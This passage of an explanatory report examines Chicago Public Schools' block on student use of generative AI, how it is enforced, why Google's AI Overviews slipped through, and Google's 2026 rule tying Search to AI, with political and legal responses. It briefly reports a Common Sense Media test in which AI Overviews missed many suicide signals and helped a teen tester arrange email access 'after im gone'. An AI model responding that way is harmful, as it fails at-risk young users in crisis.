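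The privacy argument is strongest for products that the district has not approved. Chicago Public Schools tells staff never to enter student data into them because the companies may train on it, and blocking them is a direct way to prevent that. The argument is weaker for Gemini, which staff already use under the district's agreement. The district could reasonably be stricter with students than with staff, since a teenager might tell a chatbot things that no teacher would enter about a student. But the campaigners are complaining about approved apps that send data to the same models, and a block on chatbots does not affect those apps.

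### The case for giving students access

Supporters of access argue that students need to learn about AI because they will live and work with it. Illinois has taken this position in its guidance for schools. Rebecca Winthrop, a member of the panel that advised the state, said in a press release from the Illinois State Board of Education that schools have a responsibility to help young people understand what AI can and cannot do.

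Winthrop directs the Center for Universal Education at Brookings, a research institution in Washington. The three-year pledge cites a 2026 Brookings report that concluded that the current risks of generative AI in children's education outweigh the benefits. The two positions are compatible, since a school can teach students about a technology while limiting their use of it. But Winthrop's support for the Illinois guidance suggests that the Brookings finding does not have to lead to a moratorium.

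Chicago Public Schools teaches about AI without student accounts. Besides the demonstrations in which a teacher types the prompts, it recommends "unplugged" activities that need no computer. These include classroom games for grades 3 to 5, exercises with paper, glue and string for grades 6 to 8, and a 45-minute lesson on machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data. New York requires all high school students to complete two 45-minute modules on how AI works, privacy and bias, and appropriate uses in school.

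Lessons like these can probably teach how a model works and why it makes mistakes, but they are less suited to teaching judgment. A student watching a teacher use Gemini doesn't have to decide whether to accept a fluent paragraph late at night, which is the decision that matters most for homework. It is an open question whether supervised practice would improve that judgment or just make students more used to relying on AI.

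The second argument is about students with disabilities and students learning English. Janice Jackson, a former chief executive of CPS, told Axios that technology has "a lot of benefits" for both groups because it can supplement lessons, and that schools "shouldn't throw that out". Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026) gives no evidence for these benefits. A student who struggles to read could, for example, ask a chatbot for a simpler version of a text, and one who recently arrived from Ecuador could ask about a science assignment in Spanish.

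Older software can read a page aloud or translate it, so not all of these students need a chatbot. Those who do could get an exception, as they can in Frederick County. More than one in six CPS students has an Individualized Education Program, so even a narrow exception could cover many children. It would still cover far fewer than general access would, and staff could choose a tool to fit each student's need.

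The third argument is fairness. The district acknowledges that many students may be using these tools at home. A block at school has more effect on students who depend on a school Chromebook than on those who have a laptop, a paid subscription and a parent who can explain when to trust the answers. Eng cites survey data from 2026 showing that students increasingly use AI for homework, so unequal access could affect grades.

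It is less clear that access to a chatbot at school would help poorer students learn. If a plain chatbot lowers exam results, as it did in Turkey, they would gain little from one. They would gain from a good tutoring tool and an adult to help them use it, which wealthier families can pay for more easily. Fesler and colleagues found little research on how AI affects inequality. They suggest that well-designed tools could narrow the gaps between students, but only if poorer districts can afford them.

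### A full block or only limits?

Safety is the strongest reason for a full block on chatbots. Even a rare failure could be very serious, no teacher can watch hundreds of private conversations, and the district is responsible for what it puts on a child's account. But the district objects to the guardrails that exist now, so this reason is temporary. The district should say what better guardrails would have to do and test products against that standard. Otherwise the block could continue for years without anyone checking whether it was still necessary. The same reasoning applies to AI Mode, since students can have the same kind of conversation there.

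The evidence on learning justifies less. It is a good reason to keep plain chatbots away from homework and to be especially careful with young children. It doesn't count against a teacher-supervised tutoring tool, and a trial in a few high schools would be a sensible way to test one. It also doesn't support taking AI away from teachers, as the three-year pledge would. Fesler and colleagues found that teachers who used AI spent less time preparing lessons without any loss of quality, so some research supports the district's decision to treat staff and students differently.

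Privacy justifies blocking every product without a suitable contract, which the district already does. For approved products, a better remedy is to tell parents what data leaves the app and let them refuse. Wrong answers are a reason to teach students to check them and to remove unrequested summaries, but they would not justify a ban on their own, because by the same reasoning the district would have to ban much of the web. Training and planning can fix the lack of readiness, which was the first reason the district gave, and the district could set a date for both.

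## How the block works and what it lets through

CPS has three ways to keep generative AI from students. Administrators can switch off a Google service, such as Gemini, for student accounts. A web filter can block sites such as ChatGPT and Claude. The district must also approve a product before schools may use it. CPS describes its approval process in some detail, but it has published very little about how it configures the Google services or the filter.

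### The switch for student accounts

The switch applies to the student's school account on any device. If an administrator turns Gemini off for tenth graders, they can't open it with their school accounts on a classroom Chromebook or a home computer. The switch doesn't affect personal accounts or other companies' websites.

No district document names this setting, but CPS almost certainly uses it. Staff can open Gemini and students can't, although the district manages both kinds of account. The school-by-school rollouts that Eng reported in August would also depend on a setting like this. Blocking Gemini's address on school networks would work less well, because teachers use Gemini on the same networks.

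Gemini is the only AI chatbot available to K-12 students of all ages, according to Education Week (2026). Microsoft's Copilot is off by default for school students, and an administrator can turn it on only for students 13 or older. CPS lists Copilot as closed to anyone under 18, so either its list is out of date or the district is stricter than Microsoft. OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, but it runs on personal accounts, and Anthropic bars minors from using Claude. CPS has no student version of ChatGPT or Claude to switch off, so it needs another way to keep students from using them.

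The district could use a Google setting that lets administrators decide which outside apps can connect to a school account. According to Google's help page, a student who tries an app the district hasn't reviewed may get an "Access blocked" message. CBS News may have been referring partly to this setting when it described a block "on student accounts", but neither CBS nor the district has explained the phrase.

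### The web filter

A web filter checks the address of each page a browser requests and blocks any on its list. Schools usually buy the list from a filtering company, which sorts sites into categories.

Chicago Public Schools' *AI Essentials Deep Dive* confirms that the district blocks unapproved generative AI products on its network. The blocked tools include ChatGPT and Claude, according to Focal News' *Chicago Students Could Lose Google Search as District Weighs AI Ultimatum* (2026). Ed Wagner, the chief information officer, promised on 3 December to update the district's filters. The block was still in place in early December, when CBS News' *Google faces lawsuit from parents over AI in schools* named CPS among the districts with one.

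CPS has not published its list of blocked sites or said whether it blocks chatbots individually or as a category. Companies keep releasing new chatbots, so a list of individual sites would soon miss some. Blocking the whole category would miss fewer but would probably also block some harmless sites.

The district also hasn't said whether the filter works outside school. A filter on the school network affects only devices connected to that network, while a filter installed on a laptop works wherever the student takes it. Boulder Valley in Colorado blocked ChatGPT on both its networks and its devices in March because officials were worried about an adult mode and about group chats they couldn't monitor, according to Axios' *BVSD blocks ChatGPT over new safety concerns* (2026). CPS mentions only its network, so the filter may not cover a district Chromebook that a student takes home. This matters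 to parents because much of the concern about chatbots is about homework.

### Approval under Illinois law

The approval process grew out of Illinois's Student Online Personal Protection Act (SOPPA), a privacy law that is not specific to AI. It governs what companies and schools may do with student data. The current requirements come from an amendment, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 101-0516*, and took effect on 1 July 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

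Under SOPPA, a company must sign a written agreement with a district before getting student data from it. The Illinois Association of School Boards' *Legal Matters* explains that the agreement is void if it omits any term the law requires. The association told districts to check their "click-wrap" agreements, the standard terms a user accepts by clicking a button. A teacher who clicks "I agree" to sign a class up for a free app has therefore probably not met the law's requirements, even if the app is reputable.

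CPS works with hundreds of vendors. Each submits documents for review and must sign a contract to follow the district's SOPPA policies, according to Chicago Public Schools' *Vendors and Contracts*. Vendors must protect student data, comply with federal privacy law and use the data only to provide or improve educational services, according to Chicago Public Schools' *How Vendors work with CPS*. Makers of generative AI must also promise not to train their models on that data. The same process applies to free products.

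The district invites applications once a year. Each July, it updates its EdTech Catalog, which lists products and their approval status. The catalog also shows which products have failed, so schools don't propose them again.

SOPPA requires schools to tell the public what happens to the data. According to the Learning Technology Center's *Student Online Personal Protection Act* (2025), they must post the following on their websites or make it available at their offices:

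- an explanation, in terms a layperson can understand, of what student data the school collects and shares, and why;
- a list of the companies it has agreements with, and a copy of each agreement;
- for each company, the subcontractors that may receive the data, or a link to that list.

Approval is little evidence that a product is good for learning. Chicago Public Schools tells students that an approved tool has met its standards for privacy, security and confidentiality, but not necessarily its academic standards for accuracy, bias or fairness. Badges in the catalog mark tools that may not meet the academic standards. An approved app could therefore still give wrong answers or write a student's essay. The district makes teachers responsible for monitoring how students use approved tools.

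The district also needs the filter to enforce its approval rule, and students can lose useful software when it does. CPS was stricter about student software than most Illinois districts even before it had to consider chatbots. In 2021, it added its own conditions to the standard agreements that most of those districts used, and many software companies couldn't or didn't meet them. Students lost programs for art, design, computer science, math, engineering and journalism, according to Axios' *CPS policy blocks student access to computer software* (2021). Jeff Solin, who taught computer science at Lane Tech, a Chicago high school, said he was "freaking out".

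### Why AI Overviews still appeared

AI Overviews got past all three controls. They appear on the same page as Google's ordinary results, at the same address, so a filter that blocks whole addresses has to block all of Google Search or none of it. The account switch has the same limitation. Approval does little to guard against this kind of change because the district reviews a product at one point in time, and the company can add AI later, as Google did with a search engine that schools had used for years.

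Removing only the summary requires software that can alter the page, which Wagner's office has promised. Los Angeles first told students not to interact with the summaries. Klein (2026), in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, calls this an imperfect solution because students can't easily "unsee" an answer at the top of the page.

The district largely confirmed the campaigners' claim that AI Mode and AI Overviews were still "part of every CPS kid's Google account", as Action Network put it. In a statement that Focal News quoted on 12 November, the district said it hoped to keep offering students Google's search engine "without the AI component", which implies that it had not yet removed the AI. Focal News also described the AI in Google Search as an exception to the block on student accounts.

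CPS hasn't said whether Search is on in every grade, so its statement doesn't show that the AI reached every student. The evidence on AI Mode, the part of Search that works like a chatbot, is also weaker. Seminera wrote that the district wanted to suppress the AI Overview, while Focal News, quoting much the same statement, wrote "default AI mode". In December, Wagner promised to filter out the summaries, but Kelleher doesn't mention a plan for AI Mode. If the new filter removes only the summaries, students may still be able to open AI Mode and ask it the same questions.

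The problem extends beyond search, its most visible case. Canva and PowerPoint use generative AI to help with images and layouts, and some programs use it to translate text or read it aloud. Websites may also carry AI-written material without a label. Victor Lee, an education professor at Stanford, told Klein that generative AI was "hard to disentangle" from other software. He thinks districts announcing a ban usually mean they are turning off chatbots and tools that would write an essay or solve a math problem for a student. Chicago's block fits that description fairly well.

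Kelly Clancy, a New York parent who leads a group calling for caution about AI in schools, thinks it is "a lazy argument" to give up on a ban because AI is everywhere. She has a point, since a district can keep students away from the chatbots most likely to do their homework without finding every AI feature in every program. But it should tell parents that the block is this limited, because "blocks generative AI" suggests a much broader one.

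### Amira

CPS kept Amira, its elementary reading tutor, when it dropped the Gemini plan. Amira listens through the device's microphone as a child reads and helps when the child gets stuck. A teacher with 25 students can listen to each for only a few minutes, so software that listens to all of them at once could be useful.

Amira, a tutor that listens to children read, needs speech recognition, which is older than the models behind ChatGPT. No source establishes whether it also uses generative AI. Either way, listening to a second grader read is very different from being able to write a tenth grader's essay, so the evidence that chatbots lead students to skip the work has little bearing on Amira.

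The main objection to Amira in Chicago is that it collects voice recordings. If the board adopted the full three-year pledge, including its limits on collecting these recordings, most classrooms would probably lose Amira even if it used no generative AI.

Some parents and school leaders in New Mexico are also alarmed by Amira, according to an NBC News headline on Action Network's reading list. Eng links to a report about a superintendent there who asked the state to pause required use of Amira. The organizers of the Chicago rally object more generally to replacing trained teachers with "bots and apps". This would be a strong objection if schools used Amira in place of reading with an adult, but CPS describes it as a supplement. The best evidence would be how much time children spend with Amira and how much with a teacher, which the district hasn't published.

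Not every critic wants Amira removed. Kimberly Tobin, who has two children at Burroughs Elementary, mentioned it to Focal News as an example of an approved program that relies on AI. She said that parents like her want their children to have some technology, "but we want it to be for a purpose". The district says Amira follows its policies, which offers some reassurance about privacy but doesn't show that children who use it read better. None of the reports includes results from Chicago.

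### Do dozens of approved apps share student data?

The rally's organizers claimed that dozens of approved apps share student data with AI companies, but they did not list the apps or provide evidence.

The number is plausible. The district's catalog has hundreds of products, and many AI products run on a licensed model. Chalkbeat's *NYC barred 38 AI tools in schools* (2026) reports that New York officials found 38 products that violated the city's new AI policy, including a chatbot that the Education Department had built itself. That list shows only that a large district can easily have dozens of products with AI in them. It isn't a count of apps that share student data, and some of the companies dispute their place on it.

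Under SOPPA, an app that sends identifiable student data to OpenAI should name OpenAI on its list of subcontractors. Somebody could use these lists to count the approved products that list an AI company, but neither the campaigners nor the district has published such a count. It would also have limits, since the lists show companies that may receive data, whether or not they have, and might omit an AI company that receives students' questions with the names removed.

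If the claim is true, the sharing isn't necessarily illegal. The Illinois General Assembly defines a breach as an "unauthorized acquisition" of data, and an app that sends data to a model under its agreement with the district has authorization. The district gives conflicting explanations of what those agreements allow. On its page about approved tools, Chicago Public Schools writes that companies agree not to store any data from users' interactions. In the *Deep Dive*, it explains that its agreements allow chatbots to remember earlier conversations, which requires storing some data. Parents would learn more from the contracts themselves, which they have a legal right to see.

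The organizers also overstated the problem when they said that parents have had "no knowledge or say" in the sharing. Chicago Public Schools lets parents opt their children out of specific generative AI tools, and SOPPA requires schools to make the agreements available. But each school handles opt-outs differently, and the district provides only a sample form. Parents also have to know that a reading or math app contains AI before they would think to refuse it, and few will read hundreds of vendor agreements to find out. The district could fix this cheaply by sending families a short list of the AI tools their child's school uses.

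### One homework question in four places

Suppose a ninth grader in November 2026 has to explain why muscle cells contain so many mitochondria. The student is at school, using a school Chromebook and signed in to a school account.

| Where the student asks | What probably happens |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT's website | The web filter stops the site from loading, so the student gets no answer. |
| The Gemini app | Gemini is off for the student's account, so the student gets no answer. |
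| Google Search | The results load, probably with an AI Overview that answers the question above the links. |
| An approved science app with an AI helper | The app opens, and the student gets a hint or a full answer, depending on how the company designed it. |

The student could therefore have copied a finished answer from Google Search without trying to get around the block. In that month, the block stopped students from chatting with ChatGPT or Gemini but did much less to stop them from getting a quick AI-written answer. Blocking the chatbots would have made more difference for a longer assignment, such as a five-page essay, because an AI Overview is only a short summary.

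The approved app is the hardest case to predict. The district would have checked what happens to the student's question after it leaves the app, and the company would have promised not to train a model on it. But the teacher who chose the app would have to judge whether the answer is correct and whether the app should have given a hint instead, because the review doesn't establish either.

The result could also vary between schools, if any have arranged their own Gemini rollout with the district.

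The block doesn't cover a student's own phone or personal accounts. Whether students can use chatbots there depends on their parents and the companies' age limits.

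## Google's rule that Search comes only with AI

In November 2026, students in Chicago could still get AI-written answers from Google Search, because Google gave the district no way to remove them. Google announced new controls for school accounts on 3 November, but none lets the district remove the answers and keep Search.

### Four products, off by default

Chris Phillips, Google's vice president for education, announced the change on the company's blog. The change covers the Gemini app, Gemini Notebook, Gemini in Classroom (the AI tools inside Google Classroom) and Google Search. Schwartz quotes Phillips as writing that all four will be "entirely off" for K-12 students unless an administrator turns them on.

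This reverses what Google did with Gemini in August, when it switched the chatbot on for many K-12 students who use Classroom, according to *Google will cut off search access for students at schools* (Ortutay, 2026). Students could get the chatbot then because their district had ignored its settings. If a district ignores them next year, its students will probably lose Search, since Phillips made no exception for districts that already use it.

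Administrators will have to turn on each product they want students to have. Google has not yet published the steps. If the new switches work like the current ones, a district could turn Search on for its high schools only, and it would still need parents' consent for students under 18.

"Search and A.I. are deeply integrated," Phillips told the *New York Times*, according to an excerpt reproduced in Slashdot's *Google Will Turn Off Search For Schools That Reject AI* (2026). He added that if a school has banned AI, its students will have no access to Search and will see "a message from their school that indicates it's not available". The passages of the blog post that Schwartz quotes don't mention this condition, so an administrator who read only those passages could have taken the Search switch for another useful control.

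The wording of the message also matters a little, because if it comes in the school's name, as Phillips described, many students will assume that the school took Search away.

News reports differ on what a school must accept to keep Search. CBS News gave Classroom and Notebook as examples of the AI tools a school must enable. Six days later, in *Google faces mounting backlash for controversial AI school policy* (2026), CBS News described the condition as access to "apps such as Google Classroom". Both descriptions are misleading, because the four products include only the Gemini tools inside Classroom, not Classroom itself.

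Google tried to clear this up in a post on X, promising schools "more choice, not less" because administrators could enable Gemini, Gemini Notebook and Search (Rogelberg, 2026, *Schools blocking AI from student computers will now lose access*). Ross also expects separate controls for each service. So a district can most likely refuse every form of Gemini and still have Search, provided it accepts the AI that is part of Search. A district should get this confirmed in writing, since Phillips spoke more broadly of schools that have "banned" AI.

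### What schools could control before

By July, schools already faced the choice that caused the outcry in November. eWeek's *Google Disputes Child-Safety Report on AI Search as Control Gap Persists* (2026) reported that month that schools and families had no dedicated control for turning off AI-generated answers while keeping ordinary search results.

Refusing the Gemini app didn't solve the problem. AI Mode runs on the same Gemini models, which Google restricts by age in some other products, according to The Next Web's *Common Sense Media says Google's AI Search poses an "unacceptable risk"*. Students could also end up in AI Mode without looking for it, because typing a follow-up question into an AI Overview takes them there automatically, according to PBS's *Google's AI search features pose unacceptable risk to children, new report finds*.

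Until now, a district that disliked the summaries could put off the decision, and its students would still have Search. From next year, students will have Search only if somebody turns on a product that contains generative AI. That is awkward for a district that has told parents it blocks generative AI for students, even if the search results look the same as before.

### The settings open to a district

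Districts that turn Search on will probably have two ways to set it up. They can allow AI Overviews and open-ended chat, or they can have Guided Learning replace the chat, if Ross is right about that option. With the Gemini products controlled separately, the main combinations would be these:

| What the district turns on | What its students get |
|---|---|
| None of the four products | A message that Search is unavailable. Classroom, Docs, Sheets and Drive keep working. |
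| Search with open-ended chat | Ordinary links, AI Overviews and AI Mode. |
| Search with Guided Learning | Ordinary links, and step-by-step help with homework in place of open-ended chat. AI Overviews may still appear for other searches. |
| Search and the Gemini products | Everything in Search, plus the chatbot, Gemini Notebook and the AI tools in Classroom. |

None of these settings gives students only ordinary links. A district can try to get that result with a web filter, as Los Angeles has done and Chicago has promised to do, but it would have to make sure the filter still worked each time Google redesigned the page.

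For a district with Chicago's views, Search with Guided Learning is the most tempting of the four options. It gives students the search engine without the chatbot, and comes with a promise that they will have to think. Its value as a compromise depends on how often Guided Learning starts.

### How Guided Learning works in Search

When Google's systems detect a request for homework help, Guided Learning in Search shows prompts that lead the student through the problem "without going directly to the answer", as Phillips put it. A teacher doesn't need to set it up for an assignment.

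A student might paste in a physics problem that asks how high a ball rises if it leaves the ground at 20 meters per second. An ordinary AI Overview could give the formula, the working and the answer, about 20 meters. Guided Learning might start with a question about the ball's speed at its highest point. Once the student sees that this speed is zero, the next question might be which equation connects speed, gravity and distance. The student would still have to choose the equation and do the arithmetic.

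A student who wanted to avoid the questions would soon learn to type something shorter, such as "max height formula", which Google may not recognize as homework. Google could make the system more sensitive, but then it would also interrupt students who had finished the problem and only wanted to check a formula. Phillips's description doesn't cover what happens when a student ignores the prompts and asks for the answer again. The ordinary links are still on the page, and one of them may lead to a full solution.

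Guided Learning also does nothing for searches unrelated to homework, including the most worrying ones. When Common Sense Media tested Google's AI features with accounts set up for an 11-year-old and a 15-year-old, AI Overview missed 29 percent of explicit statements about suicide and half of the indirect ones, according to PBS. One tester wrote about not needing an email account "after im gone" and asked how a parent could get into it. The AI explained how to set that up. A system that looks for physics problems and book reports would not be triggered by that search. Google disputes Common Sense Media's assessment, eWeek reported.

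As of 3 November, Google planned to start a pilot of Guided Learning in Search at selected US schools later that month, collect teachers' comments, and then expand to other districts "in the coming months". None of the reports names the schools or gives any results. Teachers can report whether the feature starts when it should and whether students find it annoying, but their comments are much weaker evidence of whether students learn more. Existing research on Guided Learning also leaves that question open.

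### When the rule takes effect

The most precise date available is "early next year", meaning early 2027. McNeal (2026) gave that date in *Google is making it harder for schools to say no to AI* on the day of the announcement, and Google repeated it in its post on X.

Other reports say that no date is set and that the rollout will begin in the United States. The first claim is consistent with "early next year", which gives a rough time but no deadline. In the passages of the blog post that Schwartz quotes, Phillips promised only to "share more specifics with schools in the coming months" before the change. Phillips mentioned the United States in those passages when discussing the Guided Learning pilot, so some of the confusion may come from mixing up two schedules. Ross lists three schedules: Guided Learning was already reaching Classroom in early November, the Search pilot was due later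 that month, and the new account controls will follow in 2027.

If the controls change in January or February, a district will have to decide about Search after only a short pilot interrupted by Thanksgiving and winter break. A district that wants to see results first may have to turn Search on without them or go without Search until it has them.

### Google's reasons

One of the two reasons Google has given for the rule is that schools wanted more control. Phillips wrote that Google had listened to "schools, teachers, leading researchers, and policymakers", and CBS News reported that the company had surveyed administrators and teachers.

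This is a believable reason for turning Gemini off by default. Google had faced complaints since August from educators, parents and experts on child development. Less than a week before the announcement, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, also asked Google to explain its research on AI in schools (Keith, 2026, *Hawley, Blumenthal Press Google on AI Risks in Schools*).

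Google relies on its second reason, that AI is too deeply integrated into Search, to explain why schools may not have Search without AI. A wish for control can't explain this, since Search without AI is one of the controls schools would most like.

Together, the two reasons lead to the rule. If AI must be off until a school turns it on, and Search always includes AI, then Search must be off too, or Google would break its promise from the first day. The loss of Search may therefore have started as a side effect of a concession on Gemini. That would be less sinister than most critics' account, but it wouldn't explain why Google won't offer Search without AI.

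### Other explanations

NPR's *Why is Google cutting off Search from AI-free schools?* (2026) reported one theory from Tracy Pizzo, who worked at Google for more than a decade, much of it on education and ethical standards for AI. Pizzo pointed to two antitrust cases, recently dismissed in Washington, in which online publishers had sued Google because AI Overviews hurt their business. The publishers' argument depended on treating AI Overviews and Search as separate products, but by Pizzo's account, the judge decided that they were one integrated product. If Google now let schools turn off AI in Search, Pizzo said, "that's evidence that they can be separated".

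The theory fits the dates and would explain why Google is refusing something that looks easy to provide. Antitrust experts interviewed by NPR "weren't entirely convinced" by it but didn't dismiss it. Google did not answer NPR's questions about the cases and referred the reporter to its original announcement.

The theory has two problems. US courts usually decide whether two things are separate products partly by whether customers want them separately. Thousands of schools asking for Search without AI would be evidence of that whether or not Google gave them a switch, so refusing one protects Google less than Pizzo suggests. Google also had no such switch before November. If its lawyers were worried about the court cases, the safest course was to leave Search alone and say nothing, but Google drew national attention to the question. The theory explains why Google won't separate the two better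 than it explains why Google announced this rule.

Many critics think Google simply wants more students to use its AI. Jared Cooney Horvath, a neuroscientist and former teacher, told Rogelberg that Google was probably "doubling down" to "try and force people to use AI", but called this a guess. Josh Golin, who directs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, told Ortutay that Google's work in schools is about "developing lifetime brand loyalty".

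Some evidence supports this motive. Rogelberg quotes an internal Google presentation from November 2020 on the value of getting students used to its products: "You get that loyalty early, and potentially for life." A Google spokesperson later said that the documents "mischaracterized our work". The presentation predates the AI features, so it is evidence of a general interest in winning young customers but not of the reason for this decision. The motive also gives Google a reason to be careful, because a district that refuses the AI will teach its students to use another search engine, which they may keep using after they graduate.

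Kelly Gonez, a member of the Los Angeles school board, called the announcement a "very cynical effort" to hold districts hostage (Merod, 2026, *How are schools responding to Google's AI Search controversy?*). Gonez said the timing was "not coincidental", because the country's two largest districts had restricted AI in September. Gonez is probably right about the timing, but it doesn't show Google's motive, because Google would also have acted at about this time if, as it says, it was responding to complaints from schools.

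A more ordinary explanation is cost. Jose Antonio Bowen, a consultant on classroom technology and former president of Goucher College, told Rogelberg that Google seemed to be streamlining its products, "surely reducing internal costs". Building and testing one version of Search for everybody is cheaper than adding a second version for schools, which pay nothing extra for it. This explanation doesn't assume that Google was acting against school districts, and it is consistent with Google changing the Gemini default under pressure but stopping when further changes would have required more engineering.

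Hank Thiele, an Illinois superintendent who has worked with Google Classroom for almost two decades, thinks Google handled the announcement badly. He told NPR that the company should have said "Our bad", and that its "AI or nothing" approach may have badly damaged schools' trust. His district teaches only high school students and wants to use AI with them.

Without internal documents, nobody outside Google can say how much each motive mattered. Cost and the wish to spread its AI are both more likely to have mattered than the court cases, because Google would have had both motives even if the publishers had never sued.

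### Could Google offer Search without AI?

Schools object to the AI-written text in Google Search, which appears in AI Overviews and AI Mode. They are not asking Google to remove the machine learning it has used for years to rank pages and interpret misspelled queries, without which Search would be much worse.

Google already leaves that text off the results page when a user adds "-ai" to a query. An account setting that did the same for every search would be a small extension.

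Guided Learning is even better evidence. Google is building a version of Search that recognizes student accounts and changes how the AI responds to them. Ross says a district will be able to choose this version over open-ended chat. If Google can change what the AI does for one district's students, it could probably also turn the AI off for them.

The Los Angeles school district disabled AI Mode on student devices at the start of the school year and AI Overviews in November, while staff kept their access, according to ABC News' *Google faces lawsuit from parents over AI in schools* (2026). It reportedly used a third-party app to block the Overviews, Merod writes. Search's ordinary links evidently work well enough without the AI for a very large district to rely on them. This is weaker evidence about Google's own systems, because an outside app may only hide a summary that Google has already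 generated.

In March 2026, Google told Britain's competition regulator that it was developing a way for website owners to keep their pages out of generative AI features in Search, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google "Developing" Opt-Out of Generative AI Features in Search* (2026). Google is willing to separate AI from Search in some respects when a regulator is involved, but this opt-out wouldn't help schools, because students would still see summaries written from other sites.

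Google could fairly reply that a switch, though easy to add, would be expensive to maintain. Each new feature would need testing with and without AI, and the plain version would fall further behind as Google builds more of the results page around AI. These are good reasons for a company to dislike the idea, but they aren't technical obstacles, and Phillips's phrase to the *New York Times*, "deeply integrated", doesn't mean that separation is impossible. ABC News later reported that Google had said it was "not possible" to take AI out of its search products, which goes further than the evidence. Ross drew the same distinction two days after the announcement. Google could almost certainly give schools a Search page without AI-written text, but has chosen not to.

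### What lawmakers have asked for

Politicians began criticizing Google within a day. Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York City, wrote that Google was using "its monopoly power to force AI into our public schools". Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, accused the company of using its search monopoly to coerce schools.

On 9 November, Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts wrote to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company, Alphabet. In a press release carried by Targeted News Service, Markey, who sits on the Senate committee that oversees commerce and technology, demanded that Google reverse the policy. In the letter, he asked whether Google would let schools turn off the AI features and keep Search. He also requested Google's research on the safety of those features and their effects on students' mental health, according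 to EconoTimes' *Markey Asks Alphabet to Keep Google Search Separate From School AI Controls* (2026).

Markey's request is the narrowest of the political demands and the closest to what Chicago wants. Schools could still choose to use Gemini, and Google would only have to build the switch it has declined to build. But a senator's letter can't compel Google to act, and there is no report of a reply.

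On 1 December, nearly 40 members of Congress, led by House Democrats Becca Balint of Vermont, Greg Casar of Texas and Pramila Jayapal of Washington, asked the Justice Department and the FTC to investigate Google (Charles, 2026, *Dem Lawmakers Accuse Google of Strong-Arming Schools and Demand a Federal Investigation*). These agencies can demand documents and take a company to court, so an investigation would be more serious for Google than a letter. Neither agency is reported to have opened an investigation.

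The members objected partly on competition grounds, writing that Google was using its dominance in search to "leap-frog" other companies that sell AI tutoring by forcing Guided Learning into Classroom. Antitrust lawyers call this tying, which means making customers take one product to get another. A company that sells a math tutor would have good reason to complain if schools took Google's version only to keep their search engine.

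The argument is stronger for Search than for Classroom. If the four products have separate switches, a school can keep Search and leave the Gemini tools in Classroom off, so it would not have to accept Guided Learning in Classroom to keep Search. It would still get AI on the search page, where Guided Learning also competes with other companies' tutors. An investigation would therefore have to start with the settings, which Google has not yet fully described.

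The members also objected that Google was still refining Guided Learning, and accused the company of treating students as "guinea pigs". All software changes after release, so that alone is not a reason to reject a product, but the objection is stronger here because a school may have to accept the feature before the pilot has produced results.

### The parents' class action

Parents from eight states sued Google on the same day, 1 December, on behalf of students and parents across the country. They filed in the federal court for the Eastern District of Texas, in Marshall. Tech Justice Law's *Class Action Lawsuit Demands Google End Compulsory AI Features in Education Setting* (2026) lists the defendants as Google, its parent company Alphabet, and its AI laboratory DeepMind. Tech Justice Law is one of four firms and organizations that brought the case. Another, the EdTech Law Center, has published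 the details of *Emma v. Google*, the North Carolina family's separate suit.

The parents allege that Google knowingly supplied schools with defective products and put access to its AI in so many parts of its education software that students could hardly avoid it. They say this has harmed children's mental health, learning and privacy. They also allege that Google used its monopoly to coerce schools, and cite the new rule for Search as an example.

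Rogelberg (2026) reports in *'America's youth are now nothing more than a business opportunity'* that the parents also object to Google's "sweeping access" to students' personal information and accuse the company of a "gateway strategy" for introducing young people to AI. The complaint is much broader than the dispute over Search, and most of it could have been filed before November.

The parents are asking for a declaration that Google has acted unlawfully and an order to "eliminate" Gemini from its education products, ABC News reported. Tech Justice Law says the order would require Google to disable the AI features in its "suite of education products". The parents are not seeking money.

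Such an order would go well beyond Markey's demand. It would take Gemini away from districts that have chosen it, such as Denver, and perhaps from teachers in Chicago, who use it under the district's privacy agreement. Yet it might not remove AI from Search. Google Search is a general product that schools can add to student accounts, so the court would have to decide whether it belongs to the education suite. If so, Google would have to build the AI-free version it has resisted. Otherwise, students could still see AI Overviews even if the parents won.

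Google told reporters it would review the claims. It said it designs its tools to help students learn in class, not to "maximize screen time or engagement", and that schools can manage access and set digital curfews. A spokesperson told Rogelberg that the company works with medical experts to test its models before release, including how they provide crisis resources. The spokesperson's statement goes further on safety than Google's earlier statements about the Search rule, which were mostly about learning. But it only describes a process, and the parents will want to see the test results.

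The change to off by default may help Google in court. From early 2027, its lawyers can argue that no student has Gemini on a school account unless a school administrator turned it on, and that parents should take their complaint to the school. Because of the rule for Search, parents can reply that a school that turns on AI to keep its search engine has not chosen freely. Google would have a better defense if it let schools turn on Search without AI.

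The parents also have to persuade the court that they can sue as a class, even though their children attend schools with different settings and some may never have used Gemini. Asking for an order instead of damages makes this easier, because the court would not have to calculate what each family lost. A final ruling before the rule takes effect is still very unlikely. The documents the case brings out may matter sooner, since they could show why Google decided against an AI-free Search for schools.

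On 2 December, Rogelberg reported that despite the suit and the letters, Google still planned to make the change early next year and still considered AI too integrated to separate from Search. Thiele expects Google to listen to feedback. Google has promised to send schools details before the rollout, and it could use that occasion to add the missing switch without withdrawing the rule.

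## How Chicago responded to Google

Google's rule conflicts with Chicago's block only over Search, because CPS can most likely refuse Google's other AI products without losing anything else. Once the rule takes effect in early 2027, a district that blocks generative AI for students must either turn on Search with the AI included or leave its students without Search.

### The November statement

On 9 November, six days after Google's announcement, CPS officials told Eng that they had not decided how to respond. A district spokesperson said the same in a longer statement, which Focal News quoted most fully on 12 November. The spokesperson said the district was "actively exploring all options to independently suppress" the AI and wanted to keep giving students Google's search engine "without the AI component". If "such an arrangement can't be reached", the district "will look to other search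 ...".

The district wanted to keep Google Search and mentioned other search engines only as a fallback. TechSpot wrote in its headline that Chicago's schools had told Google "they'd rather lose Search than be forced to accept AI", which the district didn't say. Further down, TechSpot noted that CPS had yet to respond to Google.

The headline has some basis. The district named two acceptable outcomes, Google Search without AI or a different search engine, so a reader could fairly infer that it would give up Google before accepting the AI. But a promise to "look to" other products doesn't commit the district to switching.

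The district's phrase "such an arrangement" is also unclear. It could mean an agreement with Google or any way of getting the same result, including a filter that Google has no part in. Seminera read it in the broader sense, which would mean the district needed another search engine only if its own filter failed.

### The protest on 11 November

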